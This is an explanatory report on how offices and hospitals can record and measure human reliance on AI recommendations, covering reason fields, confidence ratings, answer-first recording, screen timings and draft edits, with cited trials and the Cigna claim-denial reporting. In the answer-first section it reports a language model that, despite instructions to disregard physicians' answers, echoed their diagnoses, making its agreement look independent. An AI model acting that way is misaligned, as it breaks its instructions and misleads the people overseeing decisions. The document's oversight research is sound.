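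The caseworker might answer the first question with "The oldest payslip is from before her hours were cut". A colleague can check that against the file, and it remains useful even if the caseworker is mistaken about why she decided as she did. Her opinion of how much the recommendation influenced her may also be worth recording, but it cannot replace a measurement such as the switch fraction.

The form should also let her answer "I don't know". Ericsson and Simon describe a boy who had learned to predict from displayed patterns whether he would win on a wheel of fortune. When the experimenters asked how the winning and losing patterns differed, he said he did not know. They pressed him, and he gave a wrong description.

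## Does asking for a reason change the decision?

Asking for the reason behind a decision can change the decision. If caseworker 17 knows she will have to explain her answer on claim 4471, she may read the payslips more closely, or she may pick whichever answer is easier to explain. Researchers call this reactivity. *Reactivity to Measures of Metacognition* (Double and Birney, 2019) distinguishes positive reactivity, where recording improves performance, from negative reactivity, where recording makes performance worse.

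### Measuring reactivity

The benefits office could measure reactivity to a reason field as the difference between two override rates:

reactivity = override rate where the office asks for a reason − override rate where it does not

The office has to choose at random which cases get a reason field. If it asked for reasons only on difficult claims, the difference in override rates would partly reflect their difficulty. Suppose the software randomly picks half of a month's 1,000 recommendations, and caseworkers override 20 of the 500 with a reason field (4%) and 30 of the 500 without one (6%). The estimated effect is −2 percentage points, but chance could easily produce a gap of that size, since the 95% confidence interval runs from −4.7 to +0.7. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real fall from 6% to 4%, the office would need about 3,700 cases, or nearly four months' worth.

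If the reason field opens only after a caseworker presses Reject, the office needs to compare all cases under that rule with all cases outside it. Comparing only the cases where the field opened would be meaningless, because nearly all of them are overrides. Caseworkers also need to know in advance which rule applies to a case, or the result would miss anyone who accepts the recommendation to avoid giving a reason.

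A difference of zero does not prove that the question had no effect, because it may have prompted some overrides and discouraged as many others. Caseworkers who have to explain half their decisions may also become more careful with the other half, which would shrink the measured difference. The office could avoid this by asking for reasons from some whole teams and not others, instead of assigning single cases, but it would then need more cases, because members of a team tend to decide alike.

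### Effort, attention and audience

A reason field could change decisions because typing takes effort, because composing a reason directs attention to certain facts, or because the caseworker expects someone to read it. These causes need different remedies, and an office could find out which ones apply by testing several versions of the screen.

| What happens after the caseworker presses Reject | What this version adds |
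|---|---|
| The software records the decision | Nothing |
| She copies out a standard sentence | Effort |
| She writes a reason that she knows the software will delete | Effort and attention to reasons |
| She writes a reason that her manager and the claimant can read | Effort, attention to reasons and an audience |

If the override rate fell as soon as caseworkers had to copy a sentence, that would show that inconvenience alone discourages overrides. If it fell only in the last version, the audience would be the likely cause. The largest trials of written reasons did not separate these causes, but they show how much these causes together can change what professionals do.

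### Antibiotic prescriptions with a written justification

Doctors often prescribe antibiotics for colds and bronchitis, although viruses cause most cases and antibiotics rarely help. *Use of behavioral economics and social psychology to improve treatment* (Persell, Friedberg and colleagues, 2013) describes the plan for BEARI, a US trial of three ways to discourage such prescriptions. In one of them, "accountable justification", an alert appeared when a clinician ordered an antibiotic for a diagnosis that did not warrant it. The alert summarised the guideline and asked the clinician to type a reason, which colleagues could see in the patient's record. If the clinician typed nothing, the record would state "No justification for prescribing antibiotics was given". A clinician who cancelled the order did not have to write anything.

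The researchers first tried the alert on 28 clinicians at a single Chicago clinic and found no clear effect (Persell, Doctor and colleagues, 2016, *Behavioral interventions to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing*). The odds of prescribing an antibiotic were almost the same with the alert as without it (odds ratio 0.98). But the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.42 to 2.29, so the result is compatible with the alert cutting the odds by more than half or more than doubling them.

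The pilot had only 46 prescriptions to compare, because prescribing for these diagnoses fell from 24.7% of visits in the year before to 5.2% during the trial across all the clinicians, including those who had no alert. Persell and colleagues suspect a Hawthorne effect, in which people change their behaviour because they are being studied. They also think that clinicians who had the alert may have influenced colleagues who did not.

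To limit such influence, BEARI assigned whole practices at random and required each to have its own building. The trial ran for 18 months in 47 practices in Boston and Los Angeles, with 248 clinicians. Prescribing for the targeted diagnoses fell from 23.2% to 5.2% of visits in practices with the justification alert, and from 24.1% to 13.1% in control practices. After adjusting for earlier trends and the other two interventions, the researchers estimated that the alert reduced prescribing by 7.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 9.1).

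Prescribing fell by 18 points in the practices that had the alert, and a manager who looked only at those practices would have credited the alert with the whole fall. But prescribing also fell by 11 points in the control practices, perhaps because every clinician had studied the guidelines and knew about the trial, or because prescribing was falling anyway. An office that introduces a reason field for everyone on the same day would have no control group, so it could not make this correction.

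BEARI provides good evidence that the alert worked, but it doesn't show which part of the alert was responsible. The protocol gives several reasons to expect an effect: the alert signals what a good clinician should do, exposes the decision to colleagues' judgement and makes it easier not to prescribe than to prescribe. *The effectiveness of behavioral economics-informed interventions on physician behavioral change* (Wang and Groene, 2020) classes the same alert as a change in effort. Another BEARI intervention, which required no written reason, emailed clinicians to tell them how their prescribing compared with that of the best performers. It reduced prescribing by 5.2 points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 6.9). Social pressure can therefore account for a change of roughly this size, although the emails also told most clinicians that they were prescribing too many antibiotics.

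Other medical trials suggest the same effect, but with less certainty. *Comparative Effects of Antimicrobial Stewardship Interventions on Pediatric Antibiotic Prescribing*, a review of trials in children's medicine, found that accountability and performance feedback reduced inappropriate prescribing more consistently than other approaches. Wang and Groene describe a trial with 96 primary care doctors. Some received a list of patients eligible for statins, drugs that lower cholesterol, and had to choose whether to prescribe one and give a justification. Their prescribing rose by 4.1 percentage points compared with usual care, but the confidence interval (−0.8 to 13.1) includes zero, so the intervention may have had no effect.

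The alert could have reduced prescribing just as much if every reason clinicians typed had been false or as empty as the "CCCC" in the Saudi hospitals' records. So a reason field can improve decisions and still produce a poor record of them.

### Explaining and thinking aloud

Laboratory studies come closer to isolating the effect of attention. Ericsson and Simon's theory predicts that people can voice the thoughts they already have without changing them, but that explaining those thoughts requires new ones. In *Do procedures for verbal reporting of thinking have to be reactive?*, Fox, Ericsson and Best (2011) tested this by combining 94 comparisons between people who spoke as they worked and people who did the same task silently. The studies had nearly 3,500 participants in all.

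Thinking aloud had no detectable effect on performance (a correlation of −0.03), but describing or explaining one's thoughts improved it. Both took extra time, so the time spent talking does not explain the difference. Double and Birney cite an exception in which older adults who thought aloud scored about 11 IQ points higher on a test of abstract reasoning, although doing so did not affect their results on three other tasks.

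If the office wants to disturb a caseworker's thinking as little as possible, these findings favour asking her what she looked at and what stood out, rather than asking her to justify the decision. If it wants better decisions, asking her to explain looks attractive, because explaining improved performance in these experiments. But most of the tasks had answers that participants could reason towards, and explaining may do harm where a good judgement is hard to put into words.

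In *Thinking too much*, Wilson and Schooler (1991) found such harm in an experiment on strawberry jam. Forty-nine students tasted five jams. Before rating them, some wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam, while the others wrote about an unrelated choice. The ratings of students who gave reasons correlated 0.11 with those of trained experts, compared with 0.55 for the other students. Wilson and Schooler think that people who look for reasons settle on features that are easy to name, such as a chunky texture, and give them too much weight.

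In their second experiment, 243 students chose college courses. Students who analysed their reasons, and others who rated every feature of every course, made choices that agreed less with expert opinion than those of students who did neither. Rating everything seems to have made the courses look more alike. Similarly, a form that made a caseworker score each document in a claim might make it harder for her to see which one mattered.

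Newell and Shanks doubt that the jam study shows that thinking harms judgement. The MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making*, an extract from their book, points out that most participants tasted all five jams before explaining any, so they may have mixed up the flavours. Five people in an early version explained each jam straight after tasting it, and their ratings were closer to the experts'. Five people are far too few to settle the matter, but their results are a reason to ask the caseworker about each claim before they open the next.

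The experts' ratings are also a debatable standard for what a student ought to enjoy. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) acknowledge that a change of attitude after giving reasons is not harmful in itself and that the new attitude might even be better informed, though they suspect it often serves people worse. Benefits decisions are easier to assess, because the rules determine who is eligible. The jam result would apply mainly to the parts of the job that depend on recognition, such as an experienced caseworker's sense that a payslip looks wrong.

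### Confidence ratings

An office that finds written reasons too slow might instead ask caseworkers to rate how sure they are. A rating takes one click, but it can affect the decision too. In *Confidence judgments interfere with perceptual decision making* (Double and Birney, 2024), students saw two squares for about a sixth of a second and judged which contained more dots. When they only chose left or right, they were correct 79.2% of the time. When they gave their answer and confidence together, by choosing between "definitely left", "maybe left", "maybe right" and "definitely right", they were correct 71.3% of the time. When they answered first and rated their confidence afterwards, the figure was 79.8%.

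A rating given after an answer cannot change that answer. Expecting to give a rating could change the next answer, but apparently did not in this experiment. Some earlier studies of rating after answering found better performance, some found worse and some found no difference. The 8-point drop is a reason to keep the two steps separate, but judging dots is very different from reading a benefits claim, so the drop does not predict how many errors a combined button would cause.

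The wording may also matter. Double and Birney report that, on a test of abstract reasoning, rating their confidence helped people who already believed in their reasoning ability and hindered people who did not. *Do confidence ratings prime confidence?* (Double and Birney, 2019) reports that the word "confident" produced this kind of effect even when the rating had nothing to do with the task, and that removing the word neutralised it. Asking "How likely is it that this decision is correct?" may therefore be safer than asking "How confident are you?"

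Rating confidence can also make people worse at judging their own performance. In another experiment in the review, participants who rated their confidence throughout a reasoning task estimated their overall performance less accurately at the end than participants who gave no ratings. Those who gave ratings seem to have relied more on what they already believed about their ability. An office that collects confidence ratings from caseworkers all month and then asks them how well they did could run into the same problem.

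### Accountability and automated advice

In the antibiotic trial, writing for an audience led clinicians to follow the guideline more closely. For automation bias, the question is instead whether people check automated advice more carefully when they expect to answer for their decisions.

The psychologist Linda Skitka and her colleagues studied this bias with simulated flying tasks. In one experiment, described in *Automation*, a report for NASA, students tracked a target and watched a set of gauges. Half had a computer aid that announced events and recommended responses. The researchers told them that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges were always accurate. On six occasions the aid recommended something that the other instruments contradicted, and students followed it 3.92 times on average. On another six it failed to announce an event. Students with the aid missed an average of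 2.44 of these events, compared with 0.18 for students without it.

*Decision Making In A High-Tech World*, which introduces the group's experiments with students and commercial pilots, notes that accountability to other people had reduced many other biases, so the group had reason to hope it would help here too. But in *Automation bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues imposed different accountability demands on professional pilots in simulated flights and found no significant effect on performance. In a later analysis, pilots who said they felt accountable performed better. They had not been randomly assigned to feel that way, however, and careful pilots may simply be more inclined to feel responsible.

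Pilots may already feel so answerable for a flight that an experimenter's instructions add little. Benefits caseworkers might respond more strongly, or they might respond by agreeing with the system because that is easier to defend if a decision goes wrong. With the antibiotic alert, clinicians knew from the guideline which choice their colleagues would approve of. A reason field beside an AI recommendation could similarly signal that agreeing is the approved choice, which would push people toward the wrong decision when the recommendation is wrong.

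### Asking for reasons only when people override

A simple calculation shows why a reason that the office demands only for overrides should raise the acceptance rate. Let p be the probability, in the caseworker's view, that the recommendation is wrong. Suppose that she considers wrongly accepting and wrongly rejecting equally bad, and counts each as a loss of 1. Let k be the cost to her of writing a reason, on the same scale. Then:

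expected loss from accepting = p

expected loss from overriding = (1 − p) + k

Her best choice is to override only when p is greater than (1 + k)/2. With no reason field, k is 0 and she overrides whenever she thinks the recommendation is more likely wrong than right. If writing a reason feels a fifth as bad as making a wrong decision, k is 0.2 and the threshold rises to 60%, so she accepts a recommendation even when she believes it has a 55% chance of being wrong.

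If the office asked for a reason after every decision, k would appear on both lines and cancel out, as long as both reasons took her the same effort. They probably would not, because the system's output gives her a ready reason for accepting ("income above limit"), while she has to write her own reason for overriding. Asking for a reason either way would reduce the tilt towards acceptance but might not remove it.

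Goodwin's *Improving the voluntary integration of statistical forecasts and judgment* (2000) describes an experiment close to this situation. People often adjust a computer's sales forecast because they know of something it has missed, such as a coming promotion. Earlier research had found that they also make needless changes to reliable forecasts and ignore forecasts that would have been a good starting point. Goodwin tested three remedies. In one, the statistical forecast was the default, so people had to explicitly request a change. In another, they had to record a reason for changing it. In the third, they gave the size of the adjustment instead of a new forecast.

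Requiring a reason led people to make better use of the statistical forecasts and improved their accuracy. Requiring an explicit request without a reason did the same. The remaining method was less successful. Some of the benefit of a reason field may therefore come from the extra step, and an office that only wants fewer casual overrides could use a confirmation button instead, which would avoid filling its records with insincere reasons.

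Goodwin's experiment and BEARI both support the prediction that people are less likely to depart from a recommendation when they must give a reason for doing so. Neither compared that rule with one that requires a reason for every decision, so they do not isolate the effect of requiring reasons only for departures. BEARI's alert also enforced a guideline that experts had agreed on, whereas an AI recommendation may be wrong. The Home Office's IPIC tool is closer to the benefits office's situation, but its pilot could not isolate the effect of the reason prompt either.

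### When a changed decision is a better one

Fewer overrides are an improvement only if the overrides that disappear were mostly mistakes. The two benefits offices from earlier each receive 1,000 recommendations, of which 60 are wrong, and each office rejects 60. Suppose a new reason field cuts rejections to 40 in both.

| Office and the rejections it loses | System errors caught | Wrong decisions before | Wrong decisions after |
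|---|---|---|---|
| Careful office, loses sound and unsound rejections in proportion | 30 | 30 | 40 |
| Careful office, loses all 15 unsound rejections and 5 sound ones | 40 | 30 | 20 |
| Inattentive office, loses rejections at random | about 2 | about 112 | about 95 |

In every row, the log would show the override rate falling from 6% to 4%, so the office would again have to recheck a sample of cases.

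Research on sales forecasts suggests that if asking for a reason discourages poorly supported adjustments, those adjustments are often worth losing. *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009) examined more than 60,000 forecasts and their outcomes at four supply-chain companies. In three of the companies, people's adjustments improved accuracy on average. Large adjustments tended to help most, while small ones often made the forecast worse. Upward adjustments were much less likely to help than downward ones, which suggests optimism. A planner who has to give a reason will probably write down strong evidence of an unusual month, but may not bother to make a small change without such evidence.

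An override in the benefits office has no size, so the same filter may not work there. A caseworker's doubts can be well founded and still hard to express. If a reason field discourages her from acting on them, the office loses some of the knowledge that the system lacks, and the reasons it collects will overrepresent doubts that are easy to explain. We can't tell from the forecasting results how often this would happen.

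In BEARI, a fall in prescribing was probably an improvement, because the trial counted only diagnoses for which guidelines advise against antibiotics and excluded patients with complicating conditions. The pilot's researchers also checked for two ways the figures could mislead. Clinicians might have changed the diagnosis to one that justified an antibiotic, but the mix of diagnoses gave no sign of this. Patients might have gone without a drug they needed, so a physician reviewed the records of patients who returned with a bacterial infection within 30 days, without knowing which clinicians had the alert. An office that introduces a reason field could make similar checks, such as whether caseworkers have begun to edit the inputs instead of overriding the output.

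Asking for a reason can make override rates harder to compare over time, even when it improves decisions. Suppose the benefits office adds its reason field in April and the override rate drops from 6% to 4%. A manager who uses overrides to monitor the system might conclude that the system has improved. If a software fault then caused more errors, the override rate might only return to 6%, and the manager might not notice the fault. Leaving the field off a small random share of cases would preserve a baseline for comparison, but the office would have no recorded reasons for those cases.

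How much this matters depends on what the office wants to learn. If it asks for a reason on every claim, the entry for claim 4471 describes the decision the claimant received, and reactivity is part of how the office decides. But if it asks only during a one-month study, and caseworkers override less while it lasts, the study will miss a third of the overrides they would normally make, which may well be the ones the office knew least about.

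## Does recording a judgement before the AI output is shown solve the problem?

Caseworker 17 can only guess afterwards whether she would have refused claim 4471 without the AI system's recommendation, but the office can record her decision before showing her the recommendation. This method, answer-first recording, captures the initial judgement that an ordinary log lacks. Some researchers also expect it to make people less likely to follow wrong recommendations, because they have to think about the case themselves, but the evidence for this is mixed.

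### How answer-first recording works

For claim 4471, the method would work as follows:

1. The software opens the claim and the payslips but hides the recommendation.
2. The caseworker chooses "grant" or "refuse", then rates how likely her answer is to be correct.
3. The software stores both entries and locks them, so she cannot change them later.
4. It displays the recommendation, "refuse, income above limit".
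5. She gives a final answer, which the software stores beside the first.

If the log holds both the judgement made before the AI output was shown and the final answer, an analyst can calculate the switch fraction, or the weight of advice if the answer is a number. The office could also tell apart some of the four caseworkers who each accepted the refusal.

| What the caseworker does | First answer | Final answer |
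|---|---|---|
| Works out the income from the payslips | Refuse | Refuse |
| Doubts the oldest payslip but defers to the system | Grant | Refuse |
| Agrees with the refusal but not with its stated ground | Refuse | Refuse |
| Clicks without reading the file | Whichever button is nearer | Refuse |

The record now shows that the second caseworker deferred to the AI. The first and third caseworkers' records still look alike, because their answers before and after seeing the output can't show that the third used only part of it. The last caseworker's record could look like the second's or like those of the first and third, depending on which button she pressed.

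If the AI system is a language model, the office should also withhold the person's first answer from it until it has produced its output. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, studied 70 US physicians who diagnosed written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. Those in the answer-first group pasted their own diagnoses into the system along with the case. Although the model had been instructed to disregard the physician's answers, in a sample of 58 cases its list included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time in this group, compared with 3% when the model went first.

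*Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 configurations of eight models on 61 published cases. When the models saw a clinician's reasoning that omitted the correct diagnosis, they were on average 5.4 percentage points less likely to list it. The drop was 29.8 points for GPT-4o, an older model, and close to zero for Gemini 3 Pro. If a model repeated a caseworker's mistake in this way, the log would appear to show two independent judgements that agree.

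### The heart-sound experiment

In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested whether giving a first answer helps people resist a malfunctioning AI system. Of their 48 participants, 18 were final-year medical students, 19 were resident physicians and 11 were more experienced. Each classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal, with images of the sound on screen.

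The recordings came in four blocks of ten. The researchers set the AI's recommendations by hand so that 90% were correct in the first block, 60% in the second, 50% in the third and none in the last. In the last block, they also paired each sound with images from a different recording, as a further sign that something was wrong. They had told participants that the AI had been 96% accurate in earlier tests.

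Half the participants saw the recommendation before they heard the sound. The other half listened, gave an answer and rated their confidence before seeing the recommendation. They could then listen again before giving a final answer.

Final accuracy across both groups fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. In the last block, the answer-first group was right 52% of the time and the AI-first group 65%, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. The AI was always wrong in this block and there were only two possible answers, so every mistake matched its recommendation. The answer-first group's final answers therefore agreed with a wrong recommendation 48% of the time.

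The estimated gap between the groups is imprecise because each had only 24 people. The published averages and standard deviations imply a 95% confidence interval from about −2 to 27 percentage points. The result doesn't establish that answering first did harm, but any benefit in that block was probably small.

The answers that participants in the answer-first group gave before seeing the AI's recommendation were about as accurate in the last block as in the first. Tiredness, harder recordings or mismatched images would have made these answers less accurate too, so those factors cannot explain much of the fall in the group's final accuracy. Participants must have given up correct answers after seeing the recommendation.

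Participants' confidence in their first answers fell anyway, although the answers were no worse. Their confidence also fell sooner than their trust in the AI did. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that participants, having heard the 96% figure, questioned their own judgement rather than the system.

Few participants noticed the breakdown. Afterwards, six (12.5%) mentioned unprompted that the AI had become less reliable, three from each group. When the researchers asked directly whether the system had changed, 18 (37.5%) said they had noticed a decline, eight of them from the answer-first group. Having their own answers to compare with the AI's apparently did not help participants notice the decline.

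An analyst with the same data could have spotted the fault. Participants' first answers stayed about as accurate while the AI got worse, so the two must have disagreed more often, and the analyst could see this without knowing which was right. The override rate would have been a weaker signal, because participants accepted the AI's answer in some of those disagreements.

The experiment is a poor guide to how often this would happen in a hospital. Nearly half the participants had no professional experience, none had a patient to examine, and the blocks always came in the same order. Real faults may also be subtler than the one tested, in which the AI's accuracy fell from 90% to 0% within 40 cases.

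### Does a first answer protect people from wrong advice?

The argument for recording a judgement first is that it makes people examine the case before they can defer to the AI, since they look less carefully once they have seen its output. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a study in which radiologists' median detection rate for cancer fell from 71% to 39% when the AI wrongly suggested that there was none. They also spent less time looking at those images.

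Researchers class recording a judgement before seeing the AI output as cognitive forcing, a group of methods that interrupt quick judgements to make people think a case through. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) lists the checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" of medicine and aviation among the earlier forms.

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three forcing designs, which made people answer first, wait 30 seconds or click a button before seeing an AI's suggestion. The 199 online participants looked at pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly 75% of the time. When it picked the wrong one, participants under the three forcing designs followed it 48% of the time, compared with 64% for those who saw the suggestion at once.

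That is a real reduction, but the three designs did not differ significantly, so the study can't show that answering first works better than a delay. Much of the harm also remained with forcing. When the AI was wrong, participants found the right ingredient 27% of the time with forcing and 8% without it, but people who had no AI found it 49% of the time. Across all the meals, including those where the AI was right, forcing made no significant difference to accuracy, so it may also have led people to reject some good advice.

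Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, found a similar trade-off among professionals. Nineteen veterinary radiologists checked 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings each. Eleven saw the AI's results alongside the image, and eight had to record provisional answers first. The table covers the findings on which the researchers expected radiologists to disagree least.

| | AI shown at once | Provisional answer first |
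|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when the AI was right | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong | 62% | 66% |

On these figures, a provisional answer gains 4 points when the AI is wrong and loses 2 when it is right. If e is the share of findings that the AI gets wrong, the gain outweighs the loss only when:

4e > 2(1 − e)

This is true when e is more than one-third, but the AI in this study was wrong about only 6% of all findings. The differences are small enough to be partly chance, so the threshold is only an illustration. The threshold also gives all errors equal weight. An office that considers wrongful refusals far worse than wrongful payments might accept slightly lower accuracy to catch more wrongful refusals.

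Recent medical studies have not found a clear advantage for either order. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, physicians scored 85% when they saw the AI output first and 82% when they answered first, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher, a difference less likely to be due to chance.

AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports on a study by Pesapane and colleagues, who altered 30% of an AI's mammogram ratings by one category. The six radiologists followed an altered rating in 36.1% of cases when they saw it before giving their own, and changed a correct rating to match it in 33.9% when they saw it afterwards. Both figures roughly halved when the radiologists also saw heatmaps of the image areas behind the AI's rating, but this was in their final round of readings, after more practice.

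*Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) found that physicians who answered first ended up agreeing with the AI more than those who used it throughout. However, the answer-first group had five specialists, while the other had three specialists and three residents, so the difference may not be due to the order.

### First answers as a measurement

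Even if recording a judgement first does not improve decisions, it can show when AI advice helps and when it harms them. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, participants interpreted X-rays before and after seeing an AI's feedback. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong, with a fall of 9.6 points among students.

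In the trial by Everett and colleagues, the physicians' first answers, given without AI, scored 75%. Comparing these with their later answers showed that scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after physicians consulted the AI and fell in 12. A hospital could review those 12 cases to find out what had misled the physicians.

A change of answer is also a good moment to ask for a reason, because the person has just made it. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents rated mammograms, saw the AI's output and could then revise their rating or their confidence. When they changed a rating, they said about equally often that the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked and that they trusted it more than themselves. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason they gave was trust in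 the AI. Self-reported reasons may be inaccurate, but if the software had recorded confidence only once, it would have missed the cases where only confidence changed.

### When a first answer is a poor record

A caseworker who knows that she can revise her first answer has little reason to make it carefully. She may press either button just to make the recommendation appear, and the log will then record a first judgement that she never made. If the recommendation differs from that entry and she accepts it, an analyst will count this as deference.

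Default values make this worse. In the study by Fogliato and colleagues, every answer started at "no", and the AI flagged only 11% of findings. A radiologist who left the form untouched would have agreed with the AI on 89% of findings, the same rate as the final agreement of the group that answered first. These radiologists did identify findings, but nobody could have known that from their agreement rate. The benefits office should leave both buttons unselected by default.

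Some people may skip recording their own judgement first. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, six of the 43 physicians in the answer-first group did not always follow the procedure. Some, for instance, gave the AI the case without their own answers. Software that withholds the output until the user enters an answer would prevent this, but it can't ensure that the user thinks carefully before answering.

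The extra time needed to record a judgement first varies between studies. The veterinary radiologists took about equally long in both groups. The physicians averaged 688 seconds per case when they answered first and 631 when the AI answered first, a difference that could be due to chance. Excluding the six who did not follow the procedure, the answer-first average was 723 seconds, clearly longer than 631. That 92-second difference would add about 26 hours a month across the benefits office's 1,000 claims.

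Some employers may accept the delay for legal reasons. Michael Bernstein, a psychologist interviewed in AJMC's *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026), expects that reading scans both before and after seeing the AI output will take radiologists longer but reduce their liability for missed findings. Penn State describes an experiment in which mock jurors were harsher on a radiologist who had read the scan only once.

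People can also become attached to an answer they have just given. The veterinary radiologists revised only 70 of their 10,560 provisional answers, equivalent to about 5% of their disagreements with the AI. In the earlier study of ear disease, doctors who had given their first answers three months before switched to the AI's answer in 79% of disagreements. The two studies also differ in the doctors' experience and the AI's accuracy, so attachment is only one possible explanation. Participants in the heart-sound experiment had also just answered, yet they still gave up correct answers.

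If attachment to a first answer does matter, measurements based on first answers will understate how much the AI influences people in ordinary work. Veterinary radiologists who saw the AI's results from the start identified 71% of the findings it flagged, compared with 65% for those who answered first. A switch fraction from the answer-first group would describe only people who had already committed to an answer.

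### Tasks where the AI goes first

In some jobs, the AI influences the decision before anyone can give a judgement. A recruiter who receives a shortlist never sees the candidates the software left out. In the benefits office, hiding the recommendation would achieve little if the caseworker still relied on the system's summary of the claimant's documents.

Breast-screening programmes usually have two people read each mammogram, and some have tested AI as one of the readers. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, the AI read first and a radiologist second. Second readers had about twice the odds of deciding correctly after a wrong opinion from the AI as after one from a human. People who see an AI's output before deciding therefore do not always defer to it more than they would to a colleague's opinion.

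When an AI assistant updates its suggestions during a consultation, there is no natural point at which to lock the doctor's own answer. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) reports a study of an assistant that listens to a consultation and updates its suggested diagnoses as the doctor talks to the patient. Thirteen family doctors held 260 voice consultations with simulated patients. The researchers showed the doctors the suggestions in a random selection of consultations and generated them in the background, hidden from the doctors, in the rest.

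When the assistant was wrong, the doctor's main diagnosis matched its suggestion in 55.8% of consultations where the doctor could see the suggestion and 38.8% where the doctor could not. Doctors often made the same mistake as the assistant independently, which explains much of the agreement. The 17-point difference is an estimate of how much seeing the suggestion increased agreement on average, but it was not statistically significant.

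### Asking for first answers in a random share of cases

The benefits office could limit the extra work by asking caseworkers for first answers on a random tenth of its claims, or about 100 a month. Even this small sample would distinguish between the two versions of the office that both accept 940 of 1,000 recommendations. About six of the 100 first answers would differ from the output if caseworkers seldom disagree with the system, and about 60 would differ if they often disagree but usually accept its recommendation anyway.

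Measuring how often caseworkers switch to the AI's answer takes longer when they seldom disagree with it. Six disagreements a month add up to about 70 in a year, enough to estimate the fraction that end in a switch to within about 12 percentage points. Because the selection is random, the office could also measure how much answering first changes caseworkers' behaviour.

To discourage careless first answers, the software could withhold its recommendation on some claims and make the caseworker's first answer final. Caseworkers would not know in advance which claims these were, so they would have a reason to take every first answer seriously. A colleague could check those claims before the decision went out, since the claimants would not benefit from the AI system's advice.

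Recording a judgement first in a random tenth of claims is enough to monitor the system and the office, but it does little for an individual claimant. There would still be a 90% chance that the entry for claim 4471 contained only the recommendation and the click that accepted it.

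## What can timings, edits and test cases reveal without asking anyone?

If the benefits office asks for first answers on a tenth of its claims, it still records little more than a click for each of the other 900 a month. It can learn something about those claims without asking caseworkers anything. Its software can time how long a page stays open and compare an AI-drafted letter with the version the caseworker sends. The office can also mix in test cases whose answers it already knows.

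### Time on screen

Suppose the AI system writes a 400-word summary of each claim. At 250 words a minute, reading it takes 96 seconds. If a caseworker approves the claim six seconds after the summary appears, she would have had to read 4,000 words a minute to finish it first, so the timing rules out a full reading.

Timings can put an upper limit on how much a person could have read, but they can't establish that she read anything. Someone who approves after three minutes may have spent that time on the phone or looking at another window instead of reading the summary.

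The limit also applies only to what was on that screen. A caseworker who has already worked out the income from the payslips may need only six seconds to see that the summary matches her figure. If the screen shows only "refuse, income above limit", six seconds is long enough to read the recommendation but probably not the three payslips behind it. Timing each document separately would help if the software pauses the timer when she switches to another window.

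Staff can take a long time because the AI's output is poor as well as because they are careful. Police in Lafayette, Indiana, tested Axon's Form One, a tool that fills in parts of a police report. According to Techdirt's *Axon Insists Its AI Makes Police Reports Easier* (2026), one officer said that a form he used to complete in 30 seconds now took three minutes because of all the errors. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes an analysis of 146,000 conversations between patients and doctors, which suggests that editing an AI's reply may take doctors longer than writing their own.

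### 1.2 seconds per claim at Cigna

In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on how the US health insurer Cigna rejected certain claims. Cigna kept a list of the tests and treatments it would pay for with each illness. Software flagged claims that didn't match the list, and a company doctor signed the denials. Many US states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds. Internal documents showed that over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

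An average can hide some careful reviews among many quick ones, but it limits how many there can be:

share of cases that took at least t seconds ≤ average time ÷ t

If the average was 1.2 seconds per case, at most 2% of the cases can have taken a minute or longer, even if the others took no time. One doctor rejected 121,000 claims in January and February 2022. If she worked eight hours a day for 40 days and did nothing else, she had less than ten seconds for each claim.

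Timings alone could not show whether Cigna's doctors had opened the patients' files. Former doctors at the company told reporters that they signed denials in batches without seeing any records, and one said that 50 denials took ten seconds.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said the system existed to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that it was "incorrect" to say doctors could reject claims without examining them. It also said the reviews took place after treatment and so did not prevent anyone from receiving care. It did not answer detailed questions about the numbers.

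The figures are strong evidence that doctors did not review most of these claims individually, but they don't show how many denials were wrong. One patient appealed the denial of a $350 vitamin D test, and an outside reviewer eventually found he had needed it. Such reviews were probably rare, because Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal.

Cigna also sent its doctors a monthly scorecard of how many of these cases they had cleared, so the same kind of data that exposes hasty reviews can also encourage them. Timings are most informative when nobody's job depends on them, because if a manager penalised short times, staff might simply leave pages open for longer.

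### Comparing an AI draft with the final text

When an AI system drafts a letter, the office can store the draft and compare it with what the caseworker sends. A common measure is the edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into the other. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that researchers often use it, along with message length, to study AI-drafted replies to patients. Counting in words, an analyst can calculate:

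share changed = edit distance ÷ number of words in the draft

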